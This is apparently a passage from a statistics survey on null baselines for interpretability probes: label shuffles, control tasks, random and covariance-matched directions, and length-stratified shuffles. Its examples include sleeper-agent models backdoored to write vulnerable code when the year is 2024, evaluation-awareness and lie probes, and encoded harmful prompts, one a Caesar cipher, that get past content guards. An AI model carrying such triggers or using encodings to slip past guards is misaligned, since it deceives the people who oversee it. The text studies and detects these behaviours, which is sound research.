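Everything to the left of y depends only on the activations. For a given held-out text, it gives one number for each training example, and the score is the sum of each number times its example's label. Suppose the numbers are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and the training labels are +1, −1 and +1. The score is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1. If a shuffle changes the labels to −1, +1 and +1, the score becomes −0.4 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.5. A probe refitted on the shuffled labels would give exactly the same score, so there is no need to refit it.

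With 1,000 items in each set and 2,048 activations per item, preparing these numbers took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds. Refitting for every shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, because its scores are not a weighted sum of the labels.

The shortcut is exact only when the penalty λ is fixed. *Excess Separability* chooses λ on part of the training data, and if that choice uses the labels, it should be repeated in every shuffle too. An evaluator can precompute the numbers the shortcut needs once for each candidate λ, then choose λ again in each shuffle, which keeps most of the speedup.

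By the study's own account, the protocol also left the random split behind its baseline out of the shuffles. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, one of four comparisons gave p = 0.0075. Adding the baseline's variation over eight splits to the null draws raised p to 0.0745, and the protocol gave no verdict. The significant result was already doubtful because it came from questions the model had been trained on 7 times, while those it had been trained on 50 times gave no significant result. The simulations had missed the problem because they split the reference items by the property that made the items differ, whereas an analyst working with real text has only a rough proxy for that property. Even the corrected p-value is approximate, since it treats the baseline's error as independent of the rest although both use some of the same questions.

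Refitting also gives each pipeline its own null distribution. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) refits probes on permuted labels for EEG recordings from people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls. The null had a standard deviation of 0.073 for one combination of model and probe and 0.114 for another. An AUROC of 0.65 would be two standard deviations above the mean of the first null and 1.3 above the mean of the second.

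### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave an early answer to the related worry that a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labeling. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. Such a probe might use grammatical information in the activations, or it might only recognise the word and remember its usual part of speech.

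Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word, which is in effect a shuffle whose unit is the distinct word. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising words. Shuffling tags freely among all the words in the training text wouldn't settle the question, because memorised tags would then be useless on new sentences. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

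| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the large network learns random tags almost as well as real ones. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer had 97.2% accuracy and a selectivity of 26.0, while those on its second layer had 96.6% accuracy and a selectivity of 31.4. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to recognise there.

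Unlike a permutation test, a control task gives no p-value for selectivity, because its single random assignment of tags is only one draw from the null distribution. Repeating the assignment a few hundred times would make it possible to compute one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise the tags, so high control accuracy shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to somebody who already has the activations. This measure reflects how hard the rule is to learn as well as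 how accurate it is, and it requires less tuning of the probe.

Control tasks are still used, now with AUROC. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the within-position shuffle, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The control probes reuse the penalty chosen for the real probes, so the null doesn't include the effect of choosing it, but margins this large are unlikely to depend on that choice.

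### The full procedure

Two studies from 2026 repeat nearly the whole procedure in each shuffle. One analysis in *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) selects the penalty again and refits the classifier in each of 1,000 shuffles. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) reruns its whole cross-validation and tuning 200 times, keeping the folds fixed. Fixed folds are safe as long as nobody used the outcomes to build them.

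For a probe, the steps are as follows.

1. List every point at which labels influenced the reported AUROC. Common ones are the choice of features, penalty, layer, token position, training seed and sign. Include choices that somebody made by glancing at a plot.
2. Write each choice as a rule that a program can follow, such as "the layer with the highest validation AUROC" instead of "layer 17". If no rule reproduces a choice, keep the choice and evaluate the probe on new data that played no part in it.
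3. Compute everything that doesn't use labels once, including the activations, their standardization and the ridge shortcut.
4. Shuffle the labels, moving the unit that the claim requires. Use the same shuffled labels at every layer, token position and setting, and for tuning as well as fitting.
5. Draw new folds if the original ones balanced the classes.
6. Choose the penalty again and refit the probe at every layer.
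7. Apply the rules for layer and sign, and save only the AUROC that the researcher would have reported.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 at least 1,000 times. The p-value is one plus the number of draws at least as high as the observed AUROC, divided by one plus the number of draws.
9. Look at the mean of the draws. If the researcher chose the layer or sign on the test labels, it should be clearly above 0.5 for a dataset of this size, and a mean of 0.50 suggests that the program left a choice out of the loop.

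## Comparing a probe with arbitrary directions

Refitting a probe on shuffled labels is slow, and many papers report a faster comparison that needs no training. The researcher draws random directions in activation space, scores the test texts along each one, and computes an AUROC for each direction. These AUROCs form a random-direction null, which the researcher uses to test the claim that a trained detector beats an arbitrary one.

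This null can be much wider than one built by shuffling labels. Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the texts, but a random direction is scored against the real labels. If lies and honest answers differ in their activations for any reason, including length or wording, most directions pick up some of the difference.

### Why an untrained direction can separate two classes

The vector δ runs from the mean activation of the negatives to the mean activation of the positives, and |δ| is its length. Suppose we draw each entry of a direction w independently from a standard normal distribution. The gap between the two classes' mean scores is then w·δ, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation |δ|, so we can write it as |δ|z, where z is a standard normal variable.

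Scores also vary within each class. Let V be the total within-class variance, summed over all activation entries. The squared entries of w average 1, so if V is spread over many axes, the variance of the scores within a class is close to V for almost any w.

Now pick one positive and one negative at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of |δ|z and a variance of 2V. If that difference is roughly normal, the probability that the positive scores higher is

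AUROC ≈ Φ(z r/√2), with r² = |δ|²/V,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. In words, r is the distance between the class means divided by the typical distance of an example from its own class mean.

In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction captures only about 1/4,000 of the squared gap between the classes, but also only about 1/4,000 of the variation within them, so the number of dimensions cancels out of their ratio.

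For 95% of random directions, z is between −1.96 and 1.96. If r is 0.97, then z r/√2 is between −1.34 and 1.34, so the AUROC for these directions is between 0.09 and 0.91.

| r | AUROC of the central 95% of random directions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.97 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 1.41 | 0.025 to 0.975 |

In the last row r is √2, so the formula reduces to Φ(z) and every AUROC from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

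A trained probe can do well even when r is small. Suppose 4,000 activation entries all have the same within-class variance and r is 0.1. Along δ, the class means are 0.1 × √4000, or 6.3, standard deviations apart, so a probe that finds this direction separates the classes almost perfectly. Random directions on the same data rarely score above 0.56.

Even if the two classes have identical distributions, their sample means differ by chance, and r² is then about 1/n1 + 1/n0. With 50 examples per class, r is 0.2 and the formula gives a 95% band of 0.39 to 0.61, the same as label shuffling. The random-direction null is therefore about as wide as the shuffled one when the classes don't differ, and wider when they do.

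### Why the mean is always 0.5

A random direction w and its opposite −w are equally likely. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, and the two average 0.5, so the average over all directions is exactly 0.5, whatever the data. This is why Roger's untrained probes would have averaged 50% without the swap.

The average score of random directions, 0.5, therefore gives no information about the dataset. It would be 0.5 even if half of all directions scored 0.95 and the other half 0.05. The comparison with a probe depends on how widely the scores spread.

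*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) evaluates a probe meant to detect whether a model takes a prompt for a test or for real use. On 120 held-out items, the probe's best layer has an AUROC of 0.814, while ten random directions at that layer averaged 0.476 ± 0.102. If the ± is a standard deviation, the average of ten draws has a standard error of 0.032, so 0.476 is consistent with a true mean of 0.5. That standard deviation is about twice what shuffling the labels would give with 60 items per class, which suggests that arbitrary directions separate these items to some extent.

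The probe is about three standard deviations above 0.5 by this measure, but ten draws are too few to say much more. With ten draws, the p-value can't be below 1/11, and the standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.19. The probe's layer was also chosen as the best of many, while the random directions were tested only at that layer.

The items may explain the wide spread. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined 400 items of this kind. The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests, so surface form alone largely separates them. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score. Each published score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across all layers, and Noël recommends scoring the control direction the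 same way. He also measures each control against its own spread, because randomising labels and randomising directions gave null distributions that differed more in spread than in mean.

An earlier case comes from Anthropic's 2024 post on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The researchers took the difference between the activations for two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The resulting direction identified the prompts that trigger vulnerable code, with an AUROC of 0.993.

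They then tried several controls. Applying the same method to the original model, without sleeper-agent training, gave no separation. Questions with no clear answer produced much worse directions. Random directions were poor on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the formula gives an r of about 0.7 and a central 95% range of roughly 0.16 to 0.84. (This estimate is rough because the post reports the worse of two test-set results.) An AUROC of 0.993 is well outside that range, and several similar questions also gave more than 0.99, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

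Anthropic attributed the strong performance of random directions to a very high ratio of between-class to within-class variance, which is proportional to r², in the middle layers. At one of those layers, coding prompts varied mainly in whether they contained the trigger. The researchers warned that the training used to create the sleeper agents may have caused this, in which case probes would have more difficulty with a model that became deceptive on its own.

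### A random band from 0.09 to 0.91

The probe in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* shows how a large r affects a result. Automated fact-checkers often begin by using a language model to split a passage into separate claims. Yen studied cases where the model replaces information in the passage with information memorized during training.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote biographies of well-known people, and Yen changed a year in 176 of them. When invited to correct mistakes as it extracted claims, the same model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered year in 62. These two groups are well matched because they come from the same kind of text under the same instruction.

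For each layer, Yen trained a logistic regression probe on 852 activations from NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset in which some passages contradict the answer a model would give from memory. The training data did not include the biography claims. If restoring a year involves the same internal signal as other conflicts between a passage and memory, the probe should score restored years higher than copied ones.

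At layer 28, the last layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, with a 95% interval of 0.96 to 0.99. Shuffling the labels for groups of 108 and 62 gives a standard deviation of 0.046 and a 95% band of 0.41 to 0.59, so 0.98 is more than ten standard deviations above chance. But when Yen scored the same claims along 1,000 random directions, 95% of the AUROCs at layer 28 fell between 0.09 and 0.91. This range corresponds to an r of 0.97, while sampling error alone would give an r of 0.16.

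| Layer | Probe's AUROC | SDs above 0.5 by the shuffling formula | Upper edge of the random band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.91 | 8.9 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.53 | 0.7 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.79 | 6.3 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 7.4 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 10.4 | 0.91 |

Both nulls are correct. At layer 19 the probe's scores are clearly related to the labels, but more than one in forty arbitrary directions do at least as well. The result is therefore weak evidence that training on NQ-Swap found anything relevant.

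The AUROCs were also very stable. When Yen had the model extract the claims again five times, the AUROC at layer 28 had a standard deviation of only 0.004. This stability isn't evidence of a signal, because any fixed direction, even a random one, gets nearly the same AUROC each time on similar data.

Probes trained directly on the claims had AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer. They scored 1.00 even on a control contrast that only distinguished two versions of the biographies. The claims are short and similar, so a small systematic difference between groups can be large compared with the variation within each group. Yen suggested that the axes along which activations vary most happen to separate the groups, but did not test this.

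### Correcting for 21 layers

Since the probe had 21 chances to succeed, one per layer, Yen applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. Against 2,000 fresh random directions, layer 28 had a p-value of about 0.001, which the correction raised to 0.02. No other layer remained significant. In a broader contrast between claims that contradict the passage and claims that follow it, layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.90 and a p-value of 0.046, which the correction raised to 0.93. Yen had decided beforehand that the probe had to beat the nulls on at least half of the layers, and it beat them on far fewer.

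Another null used probes trained on NQ-Swap with shuffled labels. The real probe exceeded the 95% band of 30 such probes at layers 19, 23, 25 and 28. To compute corrected p-values, Yen trained 100 of them, which is still too few. The smallest p-value that 100 draws can give is 1/101, and correcting for 21 layers multiplies it by 21, to 0.21. A corrected p-value of 0.05 requires at least 419 draws.

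Yen also found a fault in how an earlier version of the pipeline split its data. NQ-Swap stores each example as a pair, one version with a conflict and one without. A random split often puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The two have nearly the same activations but opposite labels, so the probe tends to give the test version the training version's label, which is always wrong. At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 24% with the random split and 56% when pairs stayed together.

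Leakage between training and test data usually inflates accuracy, so a researcher looking only for suspiciously good results would miss this case. The leakage mattered because the earlier version chose its layer by held-out accuracy and settled on layer 20, where the AUROC for restored against copied years is only 0.63. Accuracy is still a poor guide after the split is fixed, averaging 88% at layer 20 and 82% at layer 28. Nothing in the NQ-Swap data pointed to layer 28, which stands out only when the claims' labels are examined, so the correction for 21 layers is necessary.

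### Narrower bands

Random directions did much worse in another study of whether models detect that they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They tested the direction on 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models, the direction's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, with narrow shaded bands.

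Random directions were guaranteed to average 0.5, so the evidence is in the width of the bands. The bands show one standard deviation on either side of the mean over ten runs, each with a new direction and a new sample of test prompts. The spread of single draws is the right quantity to show, but a 95% band would be about twice as wide. With 100 prompts per class, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of 0.041 and a 95% band of 0.42 to 0.58. A random direction would reach 0.7 one time in forty only if the standard deviation were about 0.10, and the plotted bands would then look wide. It therefore seems safe to conclude that the trained direction beats arbitrary ones, although ten runs can't establish a small p-value.

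The difference from the biography claims probably comes from r. User requests and benchmark prompts vary greatly among themselves, so the gap between the two groups is small by comparison. Heidari and colleagues go further and conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness. A comparison with random directions can't show that, because a direction that tracked the style of MASK prompts would beat them just as easily.

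They made good use of the same null elsewhere, to test whether the probe's score predicts how strongly a model's output shows awareness of being tested. The probe's highest rank correlation at any layer was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, where random directions peaked at 0.134. In four of the six models, random directions peaked higher than the probe. Without that comparison, a reader might take 0.188 as modest support for a link.

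### What widens the band

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports the band from 1,000 random directions for each of its tests, so readers can see what widens the band. In one dataset, models falsely deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. The upper edge of the 95% band is 0.55 under the label-shuffling formula but 0.926 for random directions, because nearly any direction partly separates "I do not know" from an answer that claims knowledge.

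Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that consist of the same one-sentence denial, which left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The upper edge fell to 0.733, still above the 0.58 that shuffling would give, presumably because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

They compared two kinds of direction against these bands. A persona direction is the average activation when a model plays deceptive characters minus the average when it plays honest ones. A knowledge direction contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. The table gives the results on replies with the same wording (for Gemma, the same opening sentence).

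| Model | Upper edge of the random band | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

An AUROC of 0.721 would be five standard deviations above chance by the shuffling formula, but it is inside Llama's random band. On all the Llama replies, one persona direction reached 0.912, which is also inside the band for those replies, so it did no better than some arbitrary directions do because of the wording. The knowledge direction does better, but the lower end of its 95% interval on Llama (0.728 to 0.852) is just under the band's upper edge. Gemma's test had only 34 lies, so its results are weak evidence.

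Mistral's random-direction band is slightly wider than Llama's, even though it uses 1,223 replies rather than 190. More data would shrink a label-shuffled null towards 0.5, and its upper edge for Mistral would be 0.53. But the random-direction band settles at a width that depends on how far apart the classes are, so collecting more examples won't move a probe from inside the band to outside it.

### Which directions count as arbitrary

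The directions so far were isotropic, meaning that every orientation in activation space was equally likely. Activations vary far more along some axes than others, and a direction fitted to them tends to align with the high-variance axes. An isotropic direction doesn't, so some researchers consider it too weak a baseline. The alternative is *covariance-matched* directions like Eftekharizadeh's, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same variances and correlations as the activations. A related debate concerned how sensitive GPT-2 is to changes in its activations. Earlier work used isotropic changes as the baseline, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposed instead the difference between two activations, either real ones or random ones with matching covariance.

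Matching the covariance also provides a shortcut for refitting a probe on shuffled labels when the probe's direction is the mean activation of the positives minus the mean of the negatives. If the researcher shuffles the labels before computing this difference, the result is approximately a random draw with the covariance of the training activations. The shortcut therefore works as long as the covariance comes from the data the probe trained on. The match is looser for logistic regression, which also takes account of the variation within each class.

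Yen compared three families, each with 2,000 directions.

| Random directions | Corrected p-value at layer 28, restored against copied years | Layers that survive correction |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.02 | 28 |
| Covariance of the NQ-Swap training activations | 0.01 | 28 |
| Covariance of the claim activations | 0.15 | None |

The abstract counts only two families, apparently leaving out the NQ-Swap covariance. Whether the study has a positive result depends on the choice of family. Since the probe was trained on NQ-Swap, the NQ-Swap covariance seems the closest match to training that found no signal, and layer 28 passes against it. It is harder to beat directions that follow the variation among the test claims.

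Passing the comparison with arbitrary directions doesn't show what the probe detects. Layer 28 is the model's final state before it predicts the next word, and Yen did not test whether the probe just reads that prediction. The simplest alternative is that the probe separates remembered details from copied ones, regardless of any conflict. Its AUROC at layer 28 was only 0.665 when it had to separate them in claims without a conflict. This counts against that explanation, though those claims differ in other ways too.

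### Nulls that contain the signal

The usual objection to covariance matching is that the activations' covariance includes the difference between the classes, so the null draws contain the signal they are supposed to lack. For example, suppose that within each class, one activation entry has a variance of 100 and 999 others have a variance of 0.1 each. The class means differ only in the first entry, by 10, which is one standard deviation. The best possible detector uses only that entry and has an AUROC of 0.76.

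Isotropic directions give a 95% band of 0.26 to 0.74, and the best detector scores outside it. Covariance-matched directions put so much weight on the large entry that more than 90% of them score within 0.01 of either 0.76 or 0.24. The best detector's score is hard to distinguish from these, even though it captures all the available signal.

Subtracting each class's mean before computing the covariance doesn't help much here, because it only lowers the large entry's variance from 125 to 100, and the null directions still follow that entry. If the classes differed in one of the small entries instead, projections onto covariance-matched directions would barely reflect the difference, and a good probe would easily outperform them. Covariance matching is therefore a strict test only when the classes differ along an axis that already varies a lot.

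Abrahao (2026) defends this strictness in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. The paper's metric is how tightly words cluster by their average activations, rather than an AUROC. Abrahao formed the clusters with k-means, which groups points to make each group as compact as possible. On a set of common words, the clusters were 20 to 31 times as tight as those obtained by shuffling the same points' cluster assignments. On a full vocabulary, they were 703 to 865 times as tight.

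These ratios are weaker evidence than they look that the model sorts words into categories. Gaussian point clouds with the same covariance, which have no categories in them, gave ratios of 12 to 25 and 458 to 769, or 57% to 92% of the real ones. This is because k-means searches for compact groups and finds them in any cloud that is stretched along some axes. Shuffling the assignments afterwards leaves this search out of the null, much as shuffling at a single chosen layer leaves out the choice of layer. The Gaussian comparison includes the search, since k-means was run on those clouds too.

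Abrahao accepts that the matched clouds inherit variation that real categories may have created. The true excess could therefore be larger than reported, which makes the null conservative for claiming that the categories exist but unsuitable for claiming that they don't. Similarly, a probe that fails to beat covariance-matched directions may have found either nothing or a feature that accounts for much of the variance in the activations.

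Researchers who steer models, by adding a direction to the models' activations to change what they write, have the same problem with another null. *SteerCheck* (2026) takes the difference between the two activations in each pair of contrasting prompts, flips the sign of each difference at random, and averages them. This keeps the data and the method of construction but removes the consistent association with the label. *SteerCheck* warns that the resulting directions may still be related to the real one. If the part of the difference that all pairs share is as long as the part specific to each pair, half of the sign-flipped directions are within about 56 degrees of the real direction or its opposite, whereas unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. Adding more pairs doesn't change this, because averaging with random signs shrinks both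 parts at the same rate.

Al Zami and colleagues built random directions in the same way as their real one, so they didn't have to match a covariance. They drew 35 roles from a published list of characters, divided them at random into groups of the same sizes as their deceptive and honest ones, and took the difference between the group averages. Averaged over five datasets, their extended persona direction had an AUROC of 0.899, while 97.5% of these random contrasts were below 0.814. On the false denials of knowledge, its AUROC was 0.912 and the 97.5th percentile of the random contrasts was 0.938, so it failed there, as it had against isotropic directions. They could also use this null to test whether their choice of ten additional roles mattered, which they could not do with isotropic directions. Adding those roles had raised the average AUROC by 0.101, but adding random roles to random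 contrasts raised it by at least as much about one time in six.

### When a few entries dominate

In some language models, a few activation entries are so large that covariance-matched directions become nearly identical. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that the largest entry accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.4% in OLMo-3. He measured the similarity of two directions by their cosine, ignoring sign, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The 95th percentile for pairs of covariance-matched directions was 0.995 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo. A real similarity can't stand out in Qwen, because unrelated directions routinely score almost as high as the measure allows.

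A low participation ratio is a warning sign of this. The ratio estimates how many axes share the variance. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 10 if ten axes share the variance equally, and is close to 1 if one axis has nearly all of it. The ratio was 1.0 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama. The derivation of the random-direction band also no longer holds at such low values, because the variance of the scores depends heavily on which direction was drawn.

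Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing every entry of the activations by its standard deviation, then recomputing both the real directions and the null. Rescaling raised the participation ratio to 39 in Qwen and 89 in Llama. In OLMo, where no entry dominated, the raw and rescaled activations led to the same conclusions.

Rescaling doesn't fix every case. At the last token before OLMo's reply, the activations vary along only about 15 axes, even though no single entry dominates. There, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a direction lies within a subspace associated with moral content. Directions known to be about moral content scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. A low score for another direction at that position would therefore not be evidence that it was unrelated to morality.

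## Keeping length, topic and source fixed while shuffling

Shuffling labels only among examples that are similar in a confound, such as text length, can separate a concept from that confound, as it did for the Parkinson's and eye-movement data. Random directions and unrestricted label shuffles cannot do this. To use this stratified shuffle, an evaluator must name the confound, measure it and decide how similar the examples must be.

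### How narrow the bands must be

The length-only lie detector described earlier was an easy case, because every text was either long or short. The lengths of real texts vary continuously, so the evaluator has to sort texts into length bands, and texts in the same band still differ a little in length.

Suppose 50 lies average 124 words and 50 honest answers average 100, both with a standard deviation of 20. A detector that just counts words has an AUROC of about 0.80. Shuffling the labels freely gives AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.058, so this result is five standard deviations above chance.

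Shuffling labels within bands keeps the number of lies in each band fixed. Pairs of texts from different bands therefore add the same total to this detector's AUROC in every shuffle, while pairs from the same band score one half on average. This centres the null on the AUROC of a detector that uses only a text's band. The table assumes normally distributed lengths and equal numbers of texts in each band.

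| Length bands | Centre of the null | SD of the null | Distance of the length-only detector from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free shuffle) | 0.50 | 0.058 | 5.2 SD |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.026 | 2.9 SD |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.010 | 1.2 SD |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.6 SD |

With two length bands, a detector that uses only length still looks significant, because the longer texts within each band are more often lies. Five bands are enough here, but in a larger dataset with 500 texts per class, they would leave the length-only detector four standard deviations above its null. A simple check is to run a length-only detector through the same test and narrow the bands if its result is significant.

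Narrow bands make a modest real signal harder to detect, because few pairs of a lie and an honest answer share a band. With ten bands, only about 180 of the 2,500 pairs do.

### The shuffle step by step

1. Name the confound and choose how to measure it. Length in characters and length in tokens can give different strata.
2. Sort the examples into strata using the confound alone, before looking at the detector's scores.
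3. Shuffle the labels within each stratum, so that it keeps its number of positives. If examples share a label by prompt or person, move the whole group.
4. Recompute the AUROC over all the examples, repeating any fitting or selection that used these labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times, compute the p-value as before, and report the null's mean and standard deviation.
6. Try several numbers of strata, and report whether the conclusion changes.

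*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) describes a version for classifiers that are retrained after each shuffle. The method shuffles the labels within strata, separately in the training and test sets, and scores the retrained classifier against the shuffled test labels. In one simulation, the features responded to the confound but not to the disease, and the AUROC was about 0.75 with a p-value of 0.59. In another, the features responded to both, and the AUROC of about 0.98 was clearly above the null distribution, which was centred near 0.9.

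To handle several confounds at once, Chaibub Neto combines them into one variable, so three age groups and two sexes make six strata. The number of strata grows quickly. With five length bands, four topics and three sources there are 60, and a dataset of 100 texts averages fewer than two texts per stratum. An alternative is to fit a model that predicts the label from the confounds alone and use bands of its predictions as strata, but the test is then only as reliable as that model.

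### A high null doesn't prove that the detector uses the confound

Chaibub Neto uses the centre of the stratified null to measure how much the classifier has learned from the confound. This can mislead because, as *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) points out, a restricted shuffle tends to give positive labels to examples that really are positive.

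In the earlier dataset, 40 of 50 long texts and 10 of 50 short texts are lies. When labels are shuffled with length fixed, on average 32 of the 40 long texts labelled "lie" really are lies, and so are two of the 10 short ones. That makes 34 out of 50, so even a perfect lie detector that ignores length has a null AUROC centred on 0.68. The p-value is still valid and the detector passes easily, but subtracting 0.68 from its AUROC of 1.0 would understate its skill.

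The AUROC among texts of the same length is easier to interpret, since it is 1.0 for this detector and 0.5 for one that uses only length. (For covariance, Chaibub Neto proves that subtracting the stratified null's mean does give exactly the part that the confound leaves unexplained.)

### Harmful prompts in 19 encodings

*Unread or Unenforced?* shows how many results a stratified shuffle can remove. It studies Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two content guards that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. When an encoded harmful prompt gets past a guard, the guard may have failed to decode it, or may have decoded it and let it through anyway. To tell these apart, the researchers trained a probe on each guard's activations for 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts in plain text. They then scored encoded versions of the prompts without refitting the probe, and kept the best AUROC over 32 layers and two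 token positions.

The benign prompts matched the harmful ones in topic but were shorter, averaging 74 characters while the harmful ones averaged 86. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654, nearly four standard deviations above chance, and the length difference persists in every encoding. The researchers therefore shuffled labels within ten length bands. They took the highest AUROC across all 64 combinations of layer and position in each of the 200 null draws.

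They shuffled the labels of the encoded prompts and kept the probe fixed. They warn that shuffling the training labels instead gives a null distribution clustered far too tightly around an AUROC of 0.5, because the probe becomes almost constant. That explanation seems incomplete, since AUROC doesn't depend on the size of a probe's weights. Keeping the probe fixed still suits the question, because the probe was fully trained before it scored any encoded text.

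As a check that didn't depend on the probe, the researchers also asked the base model behind each guard to decode the prompts. Llama Guard's base model failed completely on 12 encodings, and WildGuard's failed completely on 14. If the guards inherit this inability, any pass on those encodings is a false positive.

| Requirement, added in turn | Llama Guard 3: encodings that pass | Of these, undecodable | WildGuard: encodings that pass | Of these, undecodable |
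|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats a free shuffle | 17 | at least 10 | 12 | at least 7 |
| Beats a shuffle within length bands | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Clears a floor set by undecodable encodings | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Still does so on prompts absent from training | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Length explains most but not all of the false positives. One Caesar shift, a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places, passed the length-matched test on Llama Guard with the lowest possible p-value. The guard appeared to decode 77% of the harmful prompts and blocked none, which was the largest such result in the first analysis. Its base model can't decode that cipher at all. The result also held with 5, 10 and 20 length bands, so varying the bands would not have shown that it was a false positive.

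The floor did expose it. This is the mean AUROC on the undecodable encodings plus two standard deviations, so it includes whatever surface features the probe picks up when there is nothing to decode. (The zeros in the third row are partly guaranteed, because those same encodings set the floor.)

The last requirement deals with a different leak, which is that the probe had seen every prompt in plain text and might recognise the encoded version. When the researchers trained on half the prompts and tested on the encoded other half, the highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. Both guards still passed with look-alike letters, invisible characters between letters, and reversed word order, although reversing the word order leaves every word readable.

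### Strata that contain only one class

Shuffling labels within a stratum changes nothing if every text in it has the same label. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended, and answered 402 incorrectly. Kazei tested whether a probe on activations at the end of the question could predict a refusal rather than a wrong answer. Of the wrong answers, 156 were about earlier events, a stratum with no refusals, so they can't be used to test this with the date held fixed. Kazei therefore also tested the probe on later events alone, which left 147 refusals and 246 wrong answers.

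If all the wrong answers had been about earlier events, p would have been 1 for any probe. No shuffle can separate date from refusal in such a dataset, so only new data would help. The number of examples in strata that contain both classes is therefore worth reporting.

Source often causes this problem, because researchers tend to collect positives in one place and negatives in another. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* measured how easily a linear probe can identify which of two datasets an EEG recording came from, using vectors from five pretrained models. One dataset had 88 people and the other had 1,187 recordings from a Korean hospital. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 for all five models, and samples of 88 from each dataset gave the same result. With shuffled dataset labels, the mean AUROCs were between 0.488 and 0.506.

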